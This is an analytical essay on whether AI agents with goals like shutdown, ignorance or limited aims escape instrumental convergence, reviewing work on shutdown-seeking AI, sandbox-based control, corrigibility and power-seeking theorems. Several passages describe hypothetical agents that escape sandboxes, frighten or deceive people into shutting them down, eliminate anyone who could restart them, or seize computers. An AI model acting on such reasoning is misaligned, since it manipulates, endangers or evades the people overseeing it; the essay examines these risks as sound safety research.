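An agent that wants never to act can't defend its goal, because any defence would violate it. If it wants instead to take as few actions as possible, or to be inactive from tomorrow, it has a reason to act today, and a computer could help it find a shorter or surer plan. The goal "I am never active again" works like the one in the last row, because the agent can do whatever it likes before it stops.

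### Being switched off

If an agent wants only to be off and has a working switch within reach, it should press the switch, and a faster computer would not help. If it wants to be off for good, pressing the switch may not be enough, because someone could repair the machine, restart it or run a backup copy. The agent has to guard against this before it shuts down, and more computing power would help it plan how.

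The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving AI systems shutdown as their only final goal. Their argument has four premises:

1. Designers can state this goal clearly and reward it in training.
2. An agent that can reach its off-switch will use it, and will then do nothing further.
3. Designers can put a barrier in front of the switch and remove it when the agent has done some useful work.
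4. They can build the barrier so that any dangerous ability would also get the agent through it.

If all four hold, the agent works for people while it is weak and turns itself off when it becomes dangerous.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as the agent's use of computation falling below a threshold. More computation is then directly counterproductive once the agent can stop. They would train the agent by rewarding it whenever it pressed a shutdown button. But the agent might learn to care about the button itself, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making the goal "press the button and thereby shut down". It is also unclear what would have to stop if the system ran as many copies at once.

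The claim that the agent will do nothing further is the strongest part of the case. Once it has shut down, an agent can't keep checking that it is off, as it could keep checking paperclips it had made. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent can hardly believe falsely that it has ceased to exist, since believing anything requires existing. Before shutting down, however, the agent can still consider the risk that the switch will fail or that someone will turn it back on.

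The barrier gives the agent a use for computation. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the button is in a safe that opens only to someone who can break cryptographic codes, so an agent locked out of it would benefit from more processors. They accept that the agent may seem to have more reason than other AI systems to develop dangerous abilities. They reply that such abilities help with most goals, so other systems would have about as much reason to develop them, and that this agent would use them only to shut down. In defending the agent's safety this way, they concede that it is no exception to instrumental convergence while the barrier holds.

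Conitzer develops the barrier into two nested sandboxes, which are restricted environments that a program is not supposed to be able to leave. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the button lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. If designers fear unrestricted internet access, for instance, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this scheme will never build a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

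- Some lower level of ability than any dangerous one is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system in the gap between the two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and adds that an agent which can't yet shut itself down may accumulate power, possibly so that it can.

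### Provoking a shutdown, or preventing a restart

The standard objection is that the agent may get people to switch it off by deceiving or frightening them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this for an agent that values its normal task if nobody presses a shutdown button and values shutting down if somebody does. If it values shutdown enough, the agent will sacrifice some of its task to make a press more likely.

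Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent could behave alarmingly, which would reduce the value of the task to 9 but raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent. If shutdown is worth *c*, behaving normally yields 9 + 0.1*c* and behaving alarmingly yields 0.9 + 0.9*c*. The agent should therefore behave alarmingly if *c* is above about 10.1, barely more than the task is worth. For an agent that wants only shutdown, the task is worth nothing in itself, so no such threshold applies. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is general, in that agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

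Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a poor way for the agent to get shut down. If it produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, they can reduce its computing power until it can do no more harm, without quite turning it off. An agent that expects this would do better to finish its work. If "shutdown" means using less than a certain amount of computation, the designers would have to keep the agent just above that amount to avoid giving it what it wants. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that each failure teaches designers how to build a better barrier. That argument is reasonable if the agent's first provocation is a disturbing picture, but less so if it is a catastrophe. One participant in an online discussion of the proposal pointed out that the threat of shutdown deters most agents from extortion, but this agent would use extortion to get shut down.

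A second worry is that, before shutting down, the agent will remove anyone who could restart it. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might block the attempt, so the agent would do better to shut down immediately. Suppose shutting down immediately gives the agent a 99 per cent chance of staying off for ever, and first disabling everyone who could restart it would raise this to 99.9 per cent. If people would keep the agent running after a failed attempt, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about 0.9 per cent. The reply therefore works for an agent of modest ability but gets weaker as the agent becomes more capable.

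They also suggest that people who discovered such an attempt could let the agent shut down immediately. This might end the danger, but it would remove the deterrent too, because the agent would still get its 99 per cent after failing.

Conitzer would make speed part of the goal. If each further day of activity multiplies the value of shutdown by 0.9, pressing the switch now with a 99 per cent chance of staying off is worth 0.99, while spending a day to raise that chance to 99.9 per cent is worth only about 0.90. A goal of being off soon is therefore closer to a real exception than a goal of being off for ever.

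Copies and helpers make the wording matter even more. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an agent which regarded all similar systems as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure all of them were off. An agent that has to make paperclips to earn its shutdown might also build helpers that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the agent would worry about unsafe helpers for the same reasons human designers worry about unsafe AI, and would give them the shutdown goal too. This isn't convincing, because human designers have to live with what they build, while the agent needs its helpers to behave only until it is off, unless it fears they will turn it back on.

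### When an ideal agent prefers to end

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the question for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer can do the calculation it requires.

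In AIXI's hypotheses, the probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that no further observation will arrive, so that the agent has died:

$$\text{chance of death}=1-\sum_{e}P(e\mid\text{history and chosen action})$$

They prove that, for an agent maximising reward, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where its reward is always 0.

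Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment, because death is worth exactly 0. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available, since any negative total is worse than 0.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into one that seeks its own end, even though such a shift normally makes no difference to what an agent should do. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. In each round, a safe action earns 1 point. A risky action earns 2 points, but half the time it ends everything before the points arrive. Points count for half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so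 on.

| Rewards | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 3 subtracted from each reward; death still counts as 0 | −2 | −0.33 | Risky |
| 3 subtracted from each reward and from each round after death | −2 | −2.33 | Safe |

The agent's preference reverses only when the reward for death stays at 0 while all other rewards shift. If designers represent death explicitly and shift its reward too, the agent keeps its original preference.

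These agents have unlimited computing power, so the theorems aren't directly about acquiring more. But the same reasoning applies to an agent with limited computing power. Suppose it loses 0.8 points a round, and a new computer would reduce the loss to 0.2. If it can end everything now, it gets 0 with or without the computer, so the computer is useless. If it has to continue for ten rounds first, then ignoring discounting, the computer saves it 6 points.

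AIXI itself has to learn what its environment is like. Whenever it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, and it can never observe its own death as evidence to the contrary. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of death tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true chance and whether rewards are positive or negative. An agent that wanted to stop existing, and kept surviving an unreliable method, would therefore come to expect that method to fail.

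Wyeth and Hutter question the interpretation behind these results, arguing that the missing probability can equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. If the agent handles ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves its preferences unchanged, and missing probability never attracts it. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this pessimism is justified. The theorems therefore establish what an agent will do if it values termination at 0 and everything else below 0, but not that a real system with negative rewards would value termination that way.

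### Staying ignorant or simple

People sometimes value ignorance for its own sake, as Bostrom noted. Someone who has recorded a football match, for example, may not want to know the score before watching it.

Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 as long as it gives a probability of between 10 and 90 per cent to a certain huge number being prime, and 0 otherwise. It starts at 50 per cent. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time would take it outside this range whatever the result, reducing its utility to 0 even if the test used no resources. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time would leave it at 80 or 20 per cent, so its utility would still be 1. But two independent tests of that kind would agree 68 per cent of the time, leaving the agent about 94 per cent sure of the answer, so running both would reduce its expected utility to 0.32. Having a computer that can run these tests does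 no harm, provided that the agent can choose not to run them.

A faster mind is riskier for this agent than for the football fan. The agent could work out whether the number is prime just by thinking, perhaps while trying to solve some other problem, whereas the fan would need outside information to learn the score of a match.

If the fan's goal is only to not know the score now, it is already met. If the goal is never to find out, a program that removes football results from incoming messages would help. More computation could improve the filter, as long as what it detects doesn't count as the fan's own knowledge.

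Ignorance can also serve an agent whose goal is to predict accurately. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation. If it has a device that can alter its own inputs, which they call a delusion box, it will shut out the world and feed itself an easily predictable sequence, such as a constant signal, which takes hardly any computation to predict. If the environment could alter or delete the agent's code, however, the agent also has to survive, and it may need outside information to do so. An agent that instead seeks surprising observations has no reason to keep using the box, because it would learn less.

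Remaining simple is a similar goal. If an agent wants its program to stay below a certain size, any upgrade that takes it past that size is counterproductive. More hardware doesn't violate the goal unless the goal also limits hardware, but a small program may not be able to do much with it. If the agent wants to be simple for as much of the future as possible, it might accept a brief upgrade to work out how to prevent later ones.

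An agent can also give up its abilities for a reward. LessWrong's entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment, discussed by Ring and Orseau, in which an agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action. A utility maximiser should accept, but it can't recover if the offer turns out to be false. Suppose accepting yields 100 if the offer is real and 0 if it isn't, refusing yields 60, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the offer is real. Accepting without checking yields 70 on average, while a perfect check beforehand would raise the average to 88. Computation is therefore valuable to the agent until it accepts, after which it has no use for more.

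### Agents that remove themselves

Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. One of his qualifications was that an intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it had "an urgent desire to be stupid". Such a mind is possible, but it would use its intelligence to make itself stupid. The urgency matters because an agent that wanted to be stupid eventually, or permanently, might first spend years making sure that nobody could restore its abilities.

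Agents that want to be off are also hard to observe, because those that can switch themselves off do so. If a hundred of a thousand running agents want only to be off as soon as possible, and eighty of them have a switch within reach, then a moment later 920 agents are still running and only about 2 per cent of them want to be off. The eighty that are gone were real exceptions to instrumental convergence, because more computation was useless to them. The remaining twenty could use more computation to reach a switch.

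This doesn't apply to every goal in this group. An agent that wants to take no action can stay idle indefinitely, and one that wants not to know whether a number is prime can go on existing without finding out. But an idle agent is useless to owners who want work done, so they would probably replace it.

Developers may also make the exceptions rarer by trying to get more work out of these agents. Conitzer worries that when an AI manages to shut itself down, its developers will strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. Each time they do, an agent that had no use for more computation then needs it to escape the sandbox.

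## How common the exceptions are among possible goals

Bostrom claimed only that convergent goals help with a wide range of final goals, so a list of exceptions doesn't refute him. Exceptions would weaken the thesis if they made up a large share of all possible goals. But there are infinitely many possible goals, so their share depends on how one counts. In the usual order, every second whole number is even. If someone lists the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, each number still appears exactly once, but only one in three is even. Anyone who claims that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to want computation therefore has to choose a way of counting goals.

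### Swapping rewards between states

One method comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models an environment as a finite set of states and a goal as a reward for each state. Actions move the agent between states. To compare two actions, the paper takes a set of rewards, assigns them to the states in every possible order, and counts how often each action is best.

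Suppose an agent stands between two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to room X, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can go to room Y or room Z and stay there. The agent wants the highest average reward in the long run, so its brief time in the hall doesn't matter. The rewards for the rooms are 3, 2 and 1.

| Reward in X | Reward in Y | Reward in Z | Better door |
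|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The right door, which keeps an option open, is better in four of the six arrangements. With any other set of rewards, it is still strictly better in at least as many arrangements as the left door. Whenever the left door is strictly better, X has the highest reward of the three. Swapping that reward with Y's makes the right door strictly better, so each such arrangement pairs with a different one in which the right door is better.

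Ties make the result weaker than it sounds. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the right door is strictly better in two arrangements, the left door in none, and the doors tie in the other four. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, the right door is still better for "most" goals, because the definition compares only how many goals each door is strictly better for. A goal for which extra computation is useless produces the same kind of tie. Extra computation can therefore be better for "most" goals in this sense and still be useless for the majority of them.

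The left door is the best choice less often as the number of rooms on the right grows. With one room on the left, *n* rooms on the right and no two rewards equal, it is best in one arrangement out of *n* + 1. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, proves that in one small environment, avoiding shutdown is best for an agent under at least three quarters of the arrangements of any set of rewards. They suggest, without proving it, that dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man is best for the player under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

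### What holds for every discount factor

Some theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* hold however steeply the agent discounts the future, but only if the larger set of possibilities contains a copy of the smaller one, with the same events at the same times. For example, the right wing of a building meets this condition if it duplicates the left wing and has one extra passage. Even then, the larger set's advantage can disappear when the discount factor is 0. The agent then looks only one step ahead, so it compares only the entrances of the two wings, and if the rewards are random, each entrance is equally likely to have the higher reward.

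The result about shutdown doesn't need such a close match, but Turner and colleagues prove it only for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, and under most arrangements of the rewards, somewhere else is a better place to end up. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would also tend to accumulate resources.

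Acquiring a computer rarely meets the exact-match condition, because it takes time. Suppose six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in some order. The agent can have either of two outcomes now, or spend a period getting a computer and then choose among the other four. There are 15 ways to choose the two values available now. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting the computer is better in 10 of them. With a factor of 0.5, it is better in one, worse in 12 and equally good in two.

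Getting into a more powerful position can also be a detour for a patient agent. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

where *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from *s* onwards under the reward function *R*, and the expectation averages over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction turns the total into an average per period. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a position with a power of 3/4, from which it can reach three final states, and one with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach two of the same three. The weaker position is the better choice for two thirds of random goals,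 because the agent needs the stronger one only if it wants the third state.

The discussion so far assumes an agent that already follows the best possible plan, so it gains nothing by thinking faster. An appendix to the paper replaces the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. It describes an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding the one correct action among so many that their number has about ten billion digits. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states, it can choose the best of them and average 0.75, and if it could reach all five, it would average about 0.83. Better planning therefore helps on average, but for three fifths of random goals, the best of the five states is one the agent can already reach, and finding the other two is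 useless.

### Random utility functions and larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney counts utility functions over final outcomes and does not assume that rewards add up over time. He draws a utility function at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely a function is. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible functions. Functions that give every outcome the same utility must have probability zero.

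The last condition excludes indifferent agents by assumption. Tarsney reasons that a system indifferent between all outcomes has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. That is a sensible way to use the word "agent", but his theorems therefore provide no evidence that indifference is rare.

In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. By Proposition 1, if one option allows every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first option. By Proposition 2, if the first option expands the set in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.

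Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent can aim for any of them. Without a computer, it gets the one it aims for 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. With a computer, these figures are 80 and 10 per cent. This expands the set of lotteries in every direction, and the computer's value to the agent is

$$0.3\times(\text{utility of the best outcome}-\text{average utility of the three})$$

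which is above zero for every agent that isn't indifferent. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, the value is 0.1. Even an agent that is easy to satisfy gains something, because it isn't yet certain to succeed.

Proposition 1 is much weaker. Suppose an agent can already bring about outcome X for certain, and a computer would let it bring about Y for certain as well. If no two outcomes have the same utility, half of random agents prefer Y and have a use for the computer. The rest prefer X, so the computer is useless to them. Tarsney assumes that an agent chooses at random between equally good options, so half of the agents that prefer X take the computer anyway. In total, three quarters of agents take the computer, and a third of those have no use for it.

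It therefore matters whether real computers fall under Proposition 2. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power fall under it in so far as they make an agent better at achieving any end, but he admits that this assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization". The assumption is false for an agent that can already get exactly what it wants, and also if the outcomes include facts about the agent itself. An agent that has acquired a computer can no longer bring about the outcome in which it never had one, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's, and neither proposition applies.

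Tarsney discusses something similar in his conclusion. He thinks that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, no goal is convergent with probability 1, because any agent might be strongly averse to the action in question. He suggests that the weaker kinds of convergence may survive, since someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. That is plausible if the two are equally likely, but designers who build in a resource penalty deliberately make the aversion more likely.

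His fifth proposition limits what anyone can predict from power alone. Suppose an agent faces four outcomes and could have either of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of one third. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the other three with a probability of one sixth.

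| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to steer towards the good one. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of both kinds of agent. An agent with 32 finished paperclips is easy to please, so its wish for power doesn't determine whether it chooses a computer that helps it steer or a box that protects the paperclips. He adds that the prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome appeals to almost any agent with preferences.

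### What Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove what an agent with a given goal will do with resources in a region of the universe, as in their example of the agent that burns bits it doesn't care about, but they don't count goals. One of their theorems extends the result to an agent that cares about the region, but not very much. Suppose the agent can take resources from a forest with no lasting loss, and the state of the forest can change its utility by at most 5 units. If the resources would let it gain more than 5 units elsewhere, the agent will take something from the forest under every optimal strategy.

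Benson-Tilsen and Soares make assumptions that exclude many of the exceptions. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of each region's final state, so the agent doesn't discount the future or care about how it behaved along the way. More resources always give it more options, and the model can represent a penalty on acquiring them only as a preference about some region's final state. They conclude that "most agents" would have a strong incentive to take resources when doing so yields more than it uses up, but their theorems show only which agents have that incentive, not that most agents do.

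The model is also hard to apply to computing power, because its agent, like the ideal agent in the work on permutations, finds the optimal strategy without effort. The paper mentions a crude way to represent computers, in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often if it has certain resources. It leaves the question of incentives to acquire computing power to future models of agents with limited ability to reason.

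### Random desires that don't favour resources

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from a similar point but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires about entire possible worlds, including what Sia does in them. Gallow draws a value for each world independently, with the same average for every world and values equally likely to fall above or below it. In any one-off decision between two options, such as buying a computer or not buying one, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

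With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An option that leads to one world for certain has that world's value, which may be very high or very low. An option that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability has the average of their values, which varies half as much and so is less often the highest. If Sia has two certain options and one of these uncertain ones, and the values follow a bell curve, it picks the uncertain option about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent of the time. Gallow thinks cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't know beforehand which choices it would make afterwards. If so, random desires could make Sia slightly less likely to choose cognitive enhancement.

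When decisions have several steps, Gallow finds that Sia tends to preserve its present desires and to make moves that leave it more choices later. But a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends a game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans start with Russian roulette, so a Sia that commits to a whole plan at the start will probably play.

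A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of the models includes an action like acquiring technology or resources, which is meant to put the agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that plans that open up more choices are more numerous, which makes the best plan more likely to be one of them, but that their results may be less predictable, which makes it less likely. Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger.

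The commenter then argued that Gallow had misread the even odds between A and B when A and B are complete plans. Suppose ten plans are equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with getting a computer. The odds between any two plans are even, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the best plan begins with getting a computer. The commenter also described a case without either of the effects Gallow mentioned. The world is fully predictable, and the agent has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. Each action changes some number by 0.01 before the improvement and by 0.1 after it.

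Suppose the agent has 100 steps to bring a number from 0 as close as possible to a target between −10 and 10. With ordinary actions it can get no further than 1 in either direction. If it uses the first step to improve its technology, it can get as far as 9.9. The best plan starts with this improvement for nearly nine out of ten targets. The remaining targets are within reach without it, and skipping it lets the agent hit them more precisely.

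This example relies on similar worlds having similar values. If the target is 5, 4.9 is nearly as good, and 5 is equally good whether or not the agent used better technology to reach it. Gallow assigns values to worlds independently, so how much Sia likes reaching 5 with the technology is unrelated to how much it likes reaching 5 without it. Under that assumption, nothing is worth having only as a means to an outcome, because each route to the outcome has its own unrelated value. Other commenters also objected to the assumption because worlds share features. Their criticism is convincing for goals such as making paperclips or moving a number, but Gallow's result still describes an agent that cares about every detail of how an outcome comes about.

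### Dreamland and the agent that prefers shutdown

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions what anyone can learn by permuting rewards. One objection begins with an environment where the agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

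If the agent can settle in any of three places or shut down, and each option has a different reward, shutdown is best in a quarter of the possible arrangements of rewards. If 97 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, the best option is in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. The reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to expect agents to avoid shutdown would then lead us to expect most agents to go to Dreamland and stay there.

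Thorstad argues that it doesn't help a defender of the theorems to say either that most agents would enter Dreamland or that they wouldn't. If they would, designers could avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might instead notice that all the Dreamland states are much alike, and value them about as much as being shut down. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, which is the more plausible one, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and so undermines the count that made shutdown look unattractive.

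The same problem affects computers. A data centre can be in an enormous number of states, depending on the data it stores. If each counts as a separate state with its own reward, acquiring the data centre will be best for nearly all permutations, even though hardly anyone would give an agent a goal that depends on such differences.

Thorstad's other objection concerns an agent that prefers to be off. It values being shut down at 3, each of two states in the left room at 2, each of two states in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s gives an agent that prefers the right room, and swapping it with one of the 2s can give one that prefers the left. If the agent maximises its average reward, shutdown is strictly the best choice in only about 19 per cent of all possible rearrangements. But the original agent still chooses shutdown, because it acts on the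 values it has and not on the rearranged ones.

The permutations would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent system that can learn values from reasonably well-chosen training. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most permutations of that person's values favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky not to be a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would not make any of them more tempting.

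Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They point out in a footnote that their "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad's objection does not challenge the theorems, only the inference from most permutations to a particular agent. It also applies to dismissing the exceptions because they are rare. If designers deliberately build an agent that wants to be shut down, the rarity of that goal among permutations is no evidence that they have failed.

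### What the goals are about

These ways of counting differ partly because they define goals over different things. A goal can rank final outcomes or whole histories, which include everything the agent does and has along the way. Suppose an agent can already bring about outcome X for certain, and a computer would let it choose between X, Y and Z. The share of goals for which the computer makes the agent better or worse off depends on how one samples the goals.

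| How the goals are drawn | Better off | No difference | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different random utility for each outcome | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides whether each outcome is good or bad | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| The same coin tosses, leaving out indifferent agents | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A different random utility for each history | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only whether the agent has the computer matters | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

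The fourth row has four histories: X without the computer, and X, Y or Z with it. The computer makes the agent worse off if the agent's favourite history is X without the computer. It always makes some difference, because the model gives ties zero probability. Gallow makes the same assumption, which excludes every goal that ranks two worlds as equally good. One such goal is to have 32 paperclips, which every world containing them satisfies equally. A method of drawing goals can thus rule out satiable goals from the start, though a person listing goals in ordinary language would include many of them.

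If a goal can be any ranking of whole histories, there are infinitely many exceptions. For any behaviour, there is a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which the agent behaves exactly that way and 0 to all others. An agent that refuses every computer it is offered maximises one such function. Gallow proves a version of this, showing that when worlds include which option the agent chose, infinitely many desires make any given option better than all the alternatives. But infinitely many desires also make collecting as many computers as possible the best option, so having infinitely many exceptions doesn't make them common.

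These utility functions fit any behaviour and so predict nothing, which could be a reason to exclude them. But a rule that allowed only goals about final outcomes would also exclude goals that people might give a machine, such as using little electricity while it works or taking no action without permission. Counting goals can't determine which ones to include or how much weight each should have, because that depends on how the agents in question get their goals.

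## Agents that hold several goals at once

People have many goals, and AI systems trained on many kinds of task may too. Even if more computation wouldn't help an agent achieve one of its goals, it may help with another. Counting goals one by one overlooks this because it treats each agent as if it had only one goal.

### One open-ended goal among limited ones

Suppose an agent wants 32 paperclips and, much less strongly, as many stamps as possible. Its utility function is

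$$U=0.99\,S+0.01\,N$$

where *S* is 1 if the 32 paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and *N* is the number of stamps. Once the paperclips exist and nothing threatens them, the first term is 0.99 whatever the agent does next. Its options then differ only in stamps, so it chooses exactly as an agent that wanted nothing but stamps would. If a computer would help it make more stamps, it wants the computer. Cutting the weight on stamps from 0.01 to one in a billion would change none of these choices, because it would shrink the value of every option's stamps in the same proportion.

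The agent would even give up all its paperclips for 100 extra stamps, because each stamp is worth 0.01. A goal with a small weight can still outweigh the others if the quantity it counts has no upper limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them can't be fully satisfied. People stop wanting oxygen once they have enough, but many would go on improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it, so the two preferences together are insatiable. If each goal independently has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, an agent with 20 goals has a 36 per cent chance of having no open-ended goals, and an agent with 100 goals has a chance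 of about 0.6 per cent. A goal that the agent is never sure it has achieved, or wants to defend for ever, could also keep it from being satisfied.

They also explain why such an agent might not settle for resources that nobody else is using. Many people care about chimpanzees, yet humans keep destroying chimpanzee habitat because they also want land and wood, and they can use that land in addition to what they already have. An AI could likewise use the Earth's resources in addition to those of other planets. It would lose little by sparing the Earth, but it would need a reason to accept even a small loss.

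The argument is sound when an agent's limited goals are secure and its remaining options differ only in how well they serve its open-ended goal. In many real choices, however, getting more would endanger or conflict with something else the agent wants.

### When getting more puts something else at risk

Suppose the agent's interest in stamps is bounded, so that *N* is now a score that rises towards 1 as stamps accumulate. The agent has its paperclips but no stamps, which gives it a utility of 0.99. It could try to seize every computer on Earth. If it succeeds, its stamp score will be almost 1. If it fails, people will destroy the paperclips and switch it off, leaving it with a utility of 0. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 99 per cent.

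The risk it will accept depends on the weight and on the size of the prize.

| Weight on the open-ended goal | Highest acceptable risk for a full score | Highest acceptable risk for a tenth of a full score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9.1% |

The weight made no difference while the paperclips were secure, but it matters a great deal once the agent has to risk them. The weight deters the agent only from acquisitions that endanger the paperclips. The agent would still rent a server, because that hardly puts them at risk. The protection also depends on the upper bound. If every stamp counted equally, a large enough number of stamps would justify an attempt with almost no chance of success.

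An agent could instead give its paperclips strict priority, comparing options by the chance that the paperclips exist and using stamps only to break ties. It would then refuse a billion stamps if making them raised the chance of losing the paperclips by one in a trillion. Some doubt about the paperclips nearly always remains, so exact ties are rare and the stamps may never affect what the agent does. If its first goal were about a past event, such as the Moon landing, all options would tie and the agent would choose between them only by stamps.

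Giving one goal strict priority over another can make an agent use more computation. The agent that stopped after 13 checks did so because each check used resources worth a millionth of a unit. If those resources could otherwise have gone only into stamps, an agent that puts paperclips first loses no paperclips by checking again, so it continues until the checks themselves endanger the paperclips. An agent that adds the two goals together would stop earlier and use its computers to make stamps.

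A penalty on computation can also outweigh the open-ended goal if the penalty for each unit is larger than the value of the extra stamps that unit would produce.

### Useful for a goal, or pursued by an agent

Concern for other people can restrain an agent even when it risks nothing by taking more. Thorstad notes that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines the claim that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means. The second claim is harder to establish because agents have several goals and may refuse to advance one at the expense of the others. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

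Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad observes that most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

The bank robbery example is a good reply to the claim that an agent will take whatever is useful to it. But someone who won't rob a bank will usually still accept a pay rise. Similarly, an agent with such scruples would refuse to steal a data centre but could still have good reason to rent one, so computation would remain useful to it.

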